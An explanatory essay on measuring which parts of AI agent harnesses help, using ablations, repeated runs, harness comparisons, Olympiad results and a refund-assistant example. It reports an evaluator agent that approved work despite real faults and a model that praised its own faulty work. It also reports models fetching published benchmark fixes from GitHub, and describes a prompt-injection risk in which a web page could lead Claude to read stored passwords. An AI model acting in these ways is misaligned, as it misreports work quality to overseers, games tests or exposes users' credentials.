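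Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence so far is a test in which leading agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Reviewers also reject many human papers, so the rejections are better evidence that the agents fell short of publishable research than of how wide the gap is. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models and harnesses, which should show whether the gap is really growing.

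## Measuring what each part contributes

Suppose the shop's refund assistant has a tone trained on staff comparisons, an order lookup, a $100 limit and several checks, and it handles 85% of test requests correctly. The shop can't tell from that figure which parts are worth keeping, or whether one of them does harm. It can find out with ablations, which means removing one part at a time and rerunning the same requests.

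### Designing the test

In a paired comparison, the shop counts the requests that a part fixed (b) and the requests that it broke (c). If the part made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

would lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. If the lookup fixes 15 of 100 requests and breaks 10, z is 1, so chance could easily explain the five-point gain. If it fixes 150 of 1,000 requests and breaks 100, z is 3.2, which chance would rarely produce.

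The shop should also test a dummy version of the part, such as a lookup that has the same description in the prompt and accepts the same calls as the real one but returns nothing useful. Comparing the dummy with the real lookup measures what the returned data add, and comparing it with no lookup measures the effect of having a tool at all. That effect can be large, as it was with Pan and colleagues' dummy version of the reconsidering step.

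Each set-up needs several runs because identical runs can score differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each set-up ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick the most likely token, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but then one searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and solved it.

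The number of runs needed for each set-up is roughly

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the median σ that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes nine runs and a one-point difference takes 36. Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into the same problem years earlier, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts, and began to recommend reporting intervals instead of single scores.

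The test must also ensure that the model can't simply look up the answer. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that in 71% of their early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model had fetched the published fix from GitHub. They discarded these runs and cut off web access. The shop would have the same problem if an order record already included the refund that staff paid.

Testers should record cost as well as accuracy. Suppose 1,000 requests cost $40 without the lookup, with 800 handled correctly, and $60 with it, with 850 handled correctly. The average cost per correct request rises only from 5 to about 7 cents, but each of the 50 extra correct requests costs 40 cents ($20/50). The lookup is still well worth paying for if each of those 50 would otherwise take $6 of staff time.

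### Testing parts together

The value of a part depends on the model and on the other parts. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with parts they could switch on and off. One part kept a written plan in the context. Another provided tools for reading, searching and editing files. Without these tools, the model had to do everything with typed commands. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the average cost per task.

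| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Typed commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate. For the 550B model and Mistral, it mainly cut the cost per task, by about 30%, because the models spent fewer steps rechecking finished work. The file tools were essential for Mistral on the first benchmark, but it scored 7 points higher without them on a second benchmark of command-line tasks. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of two or three points could be noise.

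They removed planning and the file tools only one at a time, which can mislead when parts overlap. Suppose the shop has two checks that catch the same wrong refunds. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them separately would make both look useless, but removing both would let all those refunds through.

Parts can also depend on each other. Suppose the assistant handles 60% of requests correctly with neither a lookup nor an amount check, 75% with only the lookup, 62% with only the check, and 90% with both. The interaction is

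90 − 75 − 62 + 60 = 13 points

The check works much better with real order data, so some of the gain appears only when both are present. The check therefore appears to add only 2 points when measured by adding it to the bare model, but 15 when measured by removing it from the full system.

Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical, because even five parts have 32 combinations (2⁵). *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of how coding harnesses are built, describes the harnesses' design choices as interdependent and warns against evaluating them in isolation. A practical compromise is to remove each part from the full system one at a time, then test in pairs the parts that use the same data or catch the same errors.

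### Consistency over repeated runs

An average score also doesn't show whether a system handles the same request correctly every time. If it succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding on all k runs is pᵏ. At p = 90%, the chance of eight successes in eight runs is only 43% (0.9⁸).

A benchmark average of 90% doesn't imply that figure, however. A system that always handles nine requests in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, and it would handle 90% of requests correctly in all eight runs. Testers therefore have to work out consistency for each request and then take the average. If a request succeeds in c of m runs, the estimate is

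consistency over k runs = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. For a request that succeeds in nine of ten runs, the estimate for k = 5 is 126/252, or 50%, because half of all groups of five include the failed run.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared how many tasks two coding agents solved on an average run with how many they solved in all of five runs. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% on an average run and 15.5% in all five, while Devstral 2 solved 63.5% and 49.1%. If every task had been equally hard, the five-run figures would have been about 0.5% and 10%. They were much higher because the agents solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

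*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), measures consistency separately from accuracy. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages over tasks. A task whose runs all succeed or all fail scores 1, one with a 90% success rate scores 0.64, and one with a 50% success rate scores 0. A system that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy.

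Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The models came out over about two years and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness to faults and reworded instructions, and how well models predicted their own failures. Most models handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to how instructions were worded. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. In the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

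The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers excluded benchmark tasks that contained errors. They also ran each benchmark with a single harness. The recommendation to require more reliability from more autonomous systems still seems sensible. An assistant that drafts refunds for staff to approve can be useful at 90% reliability, but one that pays customers directly needs to do better.

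### The "tool-use tax"

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, used a dummy tool to study why a calculator can make models worse at arithmetic. They took school-level word problems and made four extra versions of each by rewording it or adding related but unhelpful text. They then moved from unaided reasoning to full tool use in three steps. The first step only put the prompt in the format used for tool calls, the second added a dummy calculator, and the third replaced it with a real one.

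| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, with written reasoning | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
| Tool-call format, no tool | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| Dummy calculator | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Real calculator | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |

For Qwen3-4B, the change breaks down as

−0.60 (format) − 54.20 (protocol) + 21.44 (execution) = −33.36 points

The protocol here means making tool calls and continuing from their results. Zhang and colleagues call the loss it causes the "tool-use tax". Using the real calculator recovered less than half of that loss.

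The net loss of 33.36 points is more certain than its split, because a different dummy could change the split and leave the total the same. A dummy that returns nothing useful may confuse a model more than a working calculator would. If so, part of the 54.20 points is harm done by the dummy, and part of the 21.44 points comes only from removing that harm.

The added text was not the main cause either, although the study presents its findings as being about such distractions. On the original problems, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% unaided and 51.2% with the calculator, a wider gap than its average over all versions. The other two models' gaps were also wider on the original problems than on average. In its wrong answers, Qwen3-4B most often made too few successful calculations to finish the problem. When a test version of the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model typed, accuracy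 rose to 89.20%.

The results of a remedy support this explanation. A small classifier checked Qwen3-4B whenever it was about to answer and could require another tool step. Together, the classifier and an instruction to reflect after each calculation raised the model's accuracy on a held-out set from 50.64% to 74.88%. The same model scored 82.64% on that set without the calculator, so removing the tool would have been simpler and more accurate.

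These results are consistent with the large gains from code interpreters on competition mathematics and very long sums, because Qwen3-4B already solved 85% of the problems tested here unaided, which left little for the calculator to improve. Of the 673 answers that were right with the real calculator and wrong with the dummy, the model had also got 603 right unaided, so the calculator added something new in only 70 cases. On a second set of questions, which required combining facts from several passages, tools lowered the three models' scores by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

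The models are also small or old, so the performance loss for a leading model of late 2026 is unknown. The shop can measure it for its own model with the same four set-ups. The test should include easy requests, because a tool can only make those worse.

### Swapping the harness

Builders can also keep the model and replace the whole harness. In published results, the difference in success ranges from almost none to 48 points, mostly because the comparisons vary in how much else they hold constant.

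The largest gaps come from leaderboards. Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, collected 64 pairs of entries in which the same model ran in two harnesses, and found a median gap of 15.6 points. One model, o4-mini, scored 6% in a general-purpose harness and 54% in one designed for software tasks. Many of the pairs also compare a specialised harness with a generic one. For some sources, Donahue took the lowest and highest scores for each model, which exaggerates the gap because scores vary even between runs with the same setup. The collection is good evidence that an unsuitable harness can greatly lower a score, but weaker evidence about how much the choice between two good ones matters.

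*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports a more controlled test. Three models each ran twice in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Switching from the simplest harness to the fullest raised success by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one harness changed it by 2.5 to 5 points. The design favours this result, because the researchers chose models with similar leaderboard scores and built very different harnesses. The simplest had no retries and no way to shorten a long history. The paper also reports that two models swapped places between harnesses in six of nine cases, but some of these swaps depend on differences of a point or two, which a rerun might reverse.

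*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of one harness. The standard one kept the full history and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself. The table shows how many of 169 software tasks a Qwen3.6 model solved with each.

| Context window | Standard | With shortening and interventions |
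|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The changes helped when the history didn't fit in the context window, but otherwise made no difference to the number of tasks solved. In the smallest window, they also raised prompt tokens per solved task from about 0.9 million to 1.1 million, because the model kept working where the standard version had stopped. Lewis ran each configuration once and did not test the changes separately. But Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern, with context management adding an average of 35.7 points in a 32,000-token window and 2.7 points in a 128,000-token window. Most refund conversations are short, so the shop would probably gain little.

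Studies of finished products find smaller differences in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in the open-source harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, and most of these differences could be chance because there were so few tasks. Tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold, from 28,142 in Goose to 1,147,740 in OpenCode with Qwen 3.6 Plus.

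Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain part of that ratio. Goose's total is only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a harness that resends the conversation each turn, so it probably leaves out some repeated text. Vats and Golev used each harness's own token count and mention this as a possible cause. Suppliers also charge less for repeated text, so the difference in dollars would be smaller than 40-fold either way.

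The study by Liu and Han has the best controls. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median harness swap changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did the median rerun. Swapping the model changed the outcome of 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

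Scores did differ between harnesses for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

The same experiment shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, no difference was significant.

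The harnesses differed more in cost than in success. The most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. Yet mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

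Small models can be much more sensitive to the harness. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, tested four of them in five harnesses on 413 software issues. The model gpt-oss-20b solved 66 issues in Codex but only two in mini-SWE-agent, where it often failed to put a command in its visible reply. Qwen3-Coder solved 100 issues in DeepSeek's harness and 101 in SWE-agent, but only 63 in both, so the outcomes differed on 75 issues (18%). Zarzycki has no matching reruns, so an unknown share of those 75 outcomes would have changed even with the same harness.

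The studies find large gaps where one harness fails mechanically, for example because the context overflows or the model can't follow the harness's format. Liu and Han cite an extreme case of a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Mature harnesses that suit the model usually differ too little in success rate for a single run to establish the difference. The shop should therefore look for mechanical failures first, then compare costs.

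### What to disclose

A score depends on both the model and the harness, so a report has to describe both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "harness card" that covers where the agent runs, its tools, context, control loop, logs, checks and permissions. They recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, the smallest design that can show whether a harness's effect depends on the model. Lewis adds time limits and the rule for choosing the final answer. The rule matters because a system that picks the best of five attempts is not comparable with one that gets a single attempt. Liu and Han ask researchers to report a rerun alongside every difference between harnesses.

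For the refund assistant, a report could contain the following.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting |
| Harness | Name, version, system prompt and any changes |
| Tools | Descriptions, error messages, and whether the model had web access |
| Context | Window size and the rule for shortening the history |
| Limits | 12 steps and $0.50 per request, number of attempts, and how the harness picks the final answer |
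| Checks | The $100 limit, and when staff stepped in during the test |
| Test requests | Their number, source and dates, and who decided the right answers |
| Runs | The result of every run of every set-up, including unchanged reruns |
| Success | Average success, success in all runs, and requests fixed and broken by each part |
| Cost | Dollars and time per correct request, with failed requests included in the total |

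## Deciding which parts to keep as models improve

A part that helped last year's model may slow down this year's without improving its results. When the shop's supplier releases a new model, the shop should rerun its tests on the whole assistant, then again with one part removed at a time. A part should stay if it still helps enough to justify keeping it, or if it enforces a rule that must hold whichever model the shop uses.

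Suppose a second model reads every outgoing message to catch false promises, at one cent per message. With the old model, this check caught 20 false promises a day, each of which would have cost $6 in staff time, so it saved $120 a day and cost $10. The new model makes only one false promise a day, so the check now saves $6 and still costs $10. The shop could drop it, or run it only on messages that refuse a refund. If those messages are a tenth of the total and contain nearly all the false promises, the check would cost $1 a day and save almost $6.

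Removing one part can change the value of the others. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model with a ledger and a file of lessons from earlier runs. The ledger alone made no measurable difference, but the two together raised the score on new tasks by 0.092. A builder who had already removed the lessons would see no measurable benefit from the ledger.

### Anthropic's harness for long-running applications

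Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes how Anthropic simplified a harness that builds whole web applications without human help. An earlier harness ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too soon as its context window filled up. Summarising the history did not fix this, so the harness regularly cleared the context and started a fresh agent with handover notes. Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, and the resets had become "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

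The next version used three agents: a planner, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that clicked through the running application like a user.

| Part | The weakness it made up for | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model finished early as its context filled | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Planner | Given a one-line request, the model built too little | Kept |
| Sprints, each covering one feature | The model lost its way on long builds | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
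| Agreement before each sprint on what counted as finished | The plan was too general to test | Dropped with the sprints |
| Evaluator | The model praised its own faulty work | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of a build |

Rajasekaran first compared this harness with a single agent on Opus 4.5, asking both for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, but the characters in its game did not respond to the controls. The full harness took six hours and cost $200, and its game was playable, though a wall blocked the way in one level. The evaluator had 27 criteria for the third sprint alone and reported specific problems, such as a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only where the mouse movement began and ended.

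The evaluator needed work too. In early runs it found real faults, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. Rajasekaran read its logs and revised its instructions several times before its grading was reasonable.

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness by removing a lot of it at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran switched to removing one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the generator could work for more than two hours without sprints. The simplified harness built a music production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70.

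The evaluator's three passes in that run cost only $10.39, but the faults it reported led to two more rounds of building, which cost $42.77. Checking and repair together made up 43% of the total cost. The extra rounds fixed important problems. After the first round, for example, users couldn't move clips along the timeline, which is a basic function of such a program.

This is a useful account of practice but not a controlled experiment. The two applications were different, Rajasekaran describes only one run of each set-up, and the person who built the harness also judged the results. The drop in cost from $200 to $124.70 therefore can't be attributed to removing the sprints. The finding about the evaluator is more useful. The evaluator still helped with work near the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do reliably, but was wasted on easier parts. Rajasekaran also expanded the harness in one place,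 adding instructions for building AI features because the training data covered this recent subject thinly.

### The dispute over hand-written code

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to expect many such parts to become obsolete. Sutton argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in their own understanding of the subject. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and a general method that used much more computation overtook this approach. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

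The lesson doesn't rule out all hand-written code. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, with little learning. Code that imitated how people understand chess was less successful. By this standard, sprints probably won't last, because they copy how human teams divide up work. The lesson hardly applies to the shop's $100 limit, which isn't meant to imitate thinking.

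Marcus draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file that let outsiders recover the agent's source code, which has more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files according to *Inside Claude Code*. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that Anthropic blamed a packaging error and told reporters no sensitive customer data had leaked. The code includes more than 40 tools with their own permission gates, and programs that manage memory and shorten the history.

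*The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, by Marcus, focuses on one component of Claude Code, print.ts, which has 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Marcus considers this classical symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with symbolic methods, and not because of scaling.

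The ordinary software around a model mostly decides matters such as whether an action needs permission or what to do after a lost connection, while the model works out how to repair the software. In the old expert systems, the rules held knowledge about medicine or credit, and the program reached its conclusions by applying them. Having many if-then branches doesn't make a harness a theory of reasoning, just as few people would call an online checkout AI because it has them. The number of lines in a harness is also weak evidence that its code does the reasoning. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines, and when Liu and Han ran the same models in it and in Claude Code, success rates were usually close.

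Marcus answers with a broader definition of symbolic AI, and argues that it does an important part of the work when a model calls a code interpreter. A speaker in a World Science Festival discussion also argued that the harness "is really symbolic AI" because it uses loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. Marcus concedes that the symbolic code in Claude Code is "a mess". He regards combining symbolic AI with learned models as only a starting point, to which developers should add explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

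This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a larger network is all that a useful product needs. But it conflates the claim that hand-written code helps now with the claims that such code will always be necessary and that it belongs inside the reasoning. Claude Code supports only the first claim, because a leaked program can't establish what future models will need, and a permission gate is not part of how the model reasons.

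Some evidence supports putting symbolic methods inside the reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a study by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz in which a hybrid system used nearly a hundred times less energy. But he acknowledges that its developers built it for a specific purpose, and he would prefer a general system that could work out what each task needs. Sutton's history is a reason for caution about purpose-built systems, which often do well until a general method catches up.

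### Three years of the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a better test of these claims because it sets new problems every year and requires full proofs. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Help during the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 (silver) | Formal proof tools, and people who translated the problems |
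| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 (gold) | No tools or internet |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 (gold) | No formal translation; it worked in ordinary language |
| 2026 | A system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron | 30 (gold) | A search over many proofs, which other model calls graded |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 (gold) | Python, and a loop of proving, checking and revising |

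Both Marcus's side and Sutton's can cite AlphaProof's 2024 result as support. Marcus lists the system as neurosymbolic because a network proposes steps and Lean checks them, but it also combines search with learning, as Sutton recommends.

The change in 2025 is harder for Marcus to explain. The score rose from 28 points in 2024 (量子位, *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场*, 2026) to 35, and the formal tools disappeared. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools. This is strong evidence that a model can write olympiad proofs without symbolic code inside its reasoning. However, Wei's statement covers only the test, and a checker may have supplied rewards during training.

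*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), was the first AI model to get a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. 量子位 reports that the model used only ordinary language, but 机器之心's more detailed *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026) reports that it also used Python for analysis. It did not use Lean, so some code had returned for calculation but not for writing the proofs. The model wrote several candidate proofs, looked for missing conditions and gaps in the logic, revised the proofs and combined the best ideas, repeating the cycle where necessary.

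Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports an informal test in which four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 42 on the same problems. The article does not describe Celia's tools. Scores from different years are not strictly comparable because the problems change. The gold-medal cutoff was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

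A comparison within one year shows more clearly what a harness adds. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the 2026 problems, both in their own harness and in the model developers' coding agents. Their harness starts each round with a fresh context and searches for counterexamples to the steps of a proof. GLM 5.2 gained 11.3 points from it, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0, and Claude Fable 5 gained nothing, apparently because it already had full marks.

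Harder problems can make this supplement useful again, even if it seems to be becoming unnecessary. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a hand-built workflow in which models solve, review and revise over several sessions. The workflow proved 251 of 304 problems in Lean-Eval, a collection of formal mathematics problems, compared with 112 in the official result for GPT-5.6. It probably also used much more computation, so its design accounts for only part of the gap. Still, the result fits Rajasekaran's view that better models change which harnesses are useful without making them all unnecessary.

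Formal proof can also catch errors that a system's own graders miss, a benefit that contest results don't show. The Nemotron system's graders estimated its score at about 32, but the official graders gave it 30. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) attributes the error to a shared blind spot, since both the grader that guided the search and a separate one made it. Human experts catch such mistakes at the Olympiad, but people who rely on a model's proof without expert graders need another outside check, which Lean can provide.

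Even then, somebody has to compare the formal proof with the original. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that combines informal reasoning with Lean. For the 2026 problems, the system also used a final judge, which marks a solution as incomplete if the informal argument contains a step that the Lean proof leaves out. AlphaProof used Lean to help find its proofs, but in newer systems Lean can be valuable mainly as a guarantee of correctness.

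### Parts that expire and parts that don't

The Olympiad results suggest that whether to keep a part depends on why it is there. A part that compensates for a model's weakness may become unnecessary once the weakness is gone, but one that supplies outside facts, authority or proof remains necessary because a more capable model still lacks them.

| Part of the refund assistant | What it supplies | What to do when a better model arrives |
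|---|---|---|
| Calculator for adding prices | Accuracy the model may lack | Remove it if the totals are equally reliable without it |
| Instruction to handle one item at a time | Order in long requests | Remove it unless results get worse |
| Training on staff comparisons | The shop's preferred tone | Compare with the new model's ordinary replies |
| Order lookup | Facts from outside the model | Keep it, but try a simpler version |
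| $100 limit and staff approval | The owner's authority | Keep them unless the owner changes the limit |
| Hidden tests for the refund function | Evidence that the code works | Keep them, and add new cases |

Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. A future model might judge refunds better than the shop's staff do, but that wouldn't give it permission to spend the owner's money. The owner should decide whether to raise the limit, for example to $200 after a year of good results, and switching models should not change it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control. Users can undo most controls, but not a policy that their organisation manages.

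Developers also train models to do some work that once needed a supplement. In Mohsenvand's tests, three leading models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits without mistakes, almost certainly without tools, so a calculator adds less to them than it did to older models. Models can also take over jobs from the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter its own tool results raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model chose what to keep, but it still needed an interpreter to run the filter.

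Training with a tool can make a model depend on it. *HarnessForge* (2026) adapted a model and its harness to each other over three rounds. Without the changes to the harness, final scores on two benchmarks were 6.15 and 5.00 points lower, and without the changes to the model they were 2.56 and 3.00 points lower. If a model has practised with certain tools, a drop in its scores after one is removed may partly reflect that practice rather than a lasting need for the tool. The shop's order lookup does meet a lasting need, because training can teach a model to use it well but can't supply orders placed after training.

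### Safeguards that rarely act

The removal test works badly for rare events. Suppose a safeguard blocks a serious mistake once in 10,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no such case (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), so removing the safeguard would probably seem harmless. At 1,000 requests a day, the safeguard would block about 36 mistakes a year. If each mistake costs the shop $500, removing the safeguard would cost it about $18,000 a year.

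The shop should write tests that provoke these cases, such as two $60 refunds on the same order, instead of waiting for them to occur. It can also leave the safeguard on and count how often the new model proposes something the safeguard blocks. As with the arithmetic tests, a count of zero means little in a small sample, and the shop would need about 30,000 requests for an event this rare. The shop has little to gain from removing a check that uses almost no resources, like the $100 limit. If such a check blocks too many legitimate requests, the shop should correct the rule.

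Tests that builders have used while developing a harness can also fail to show the value of a safeguard. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* describes an experiment that removed an exit gate, a check at the end of a 4-billion-parameter model's work. Removing it did not lower scores on the development tests, but the share of new tasks on which the agent delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%. The shop should therefore set some requests aside and use them only to decide which parts to remove.

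Better models can make a safeguard more necessary. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, code written by Claude ran in the same environment as the passwords for other services, so a hidden instruction in a web page could have led Claude to read them. Anthropic considered limiting what each password could do, but that would have relied on an assumption about what Claude could not do with limited access, and that assumption becomes less safe as Claude improves. Anthropic instead moved the passwords out of the generated code's reach.

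The same service separates the session log, the harness, and the environment in which code runs, so that Anthropic can replace one without changing the others. The shop could do this on a small scale by keeping its payment checks and order log in one program and its prompts and planning steps in another. Its staff could then rewrite the second program for each new model without touching the first.
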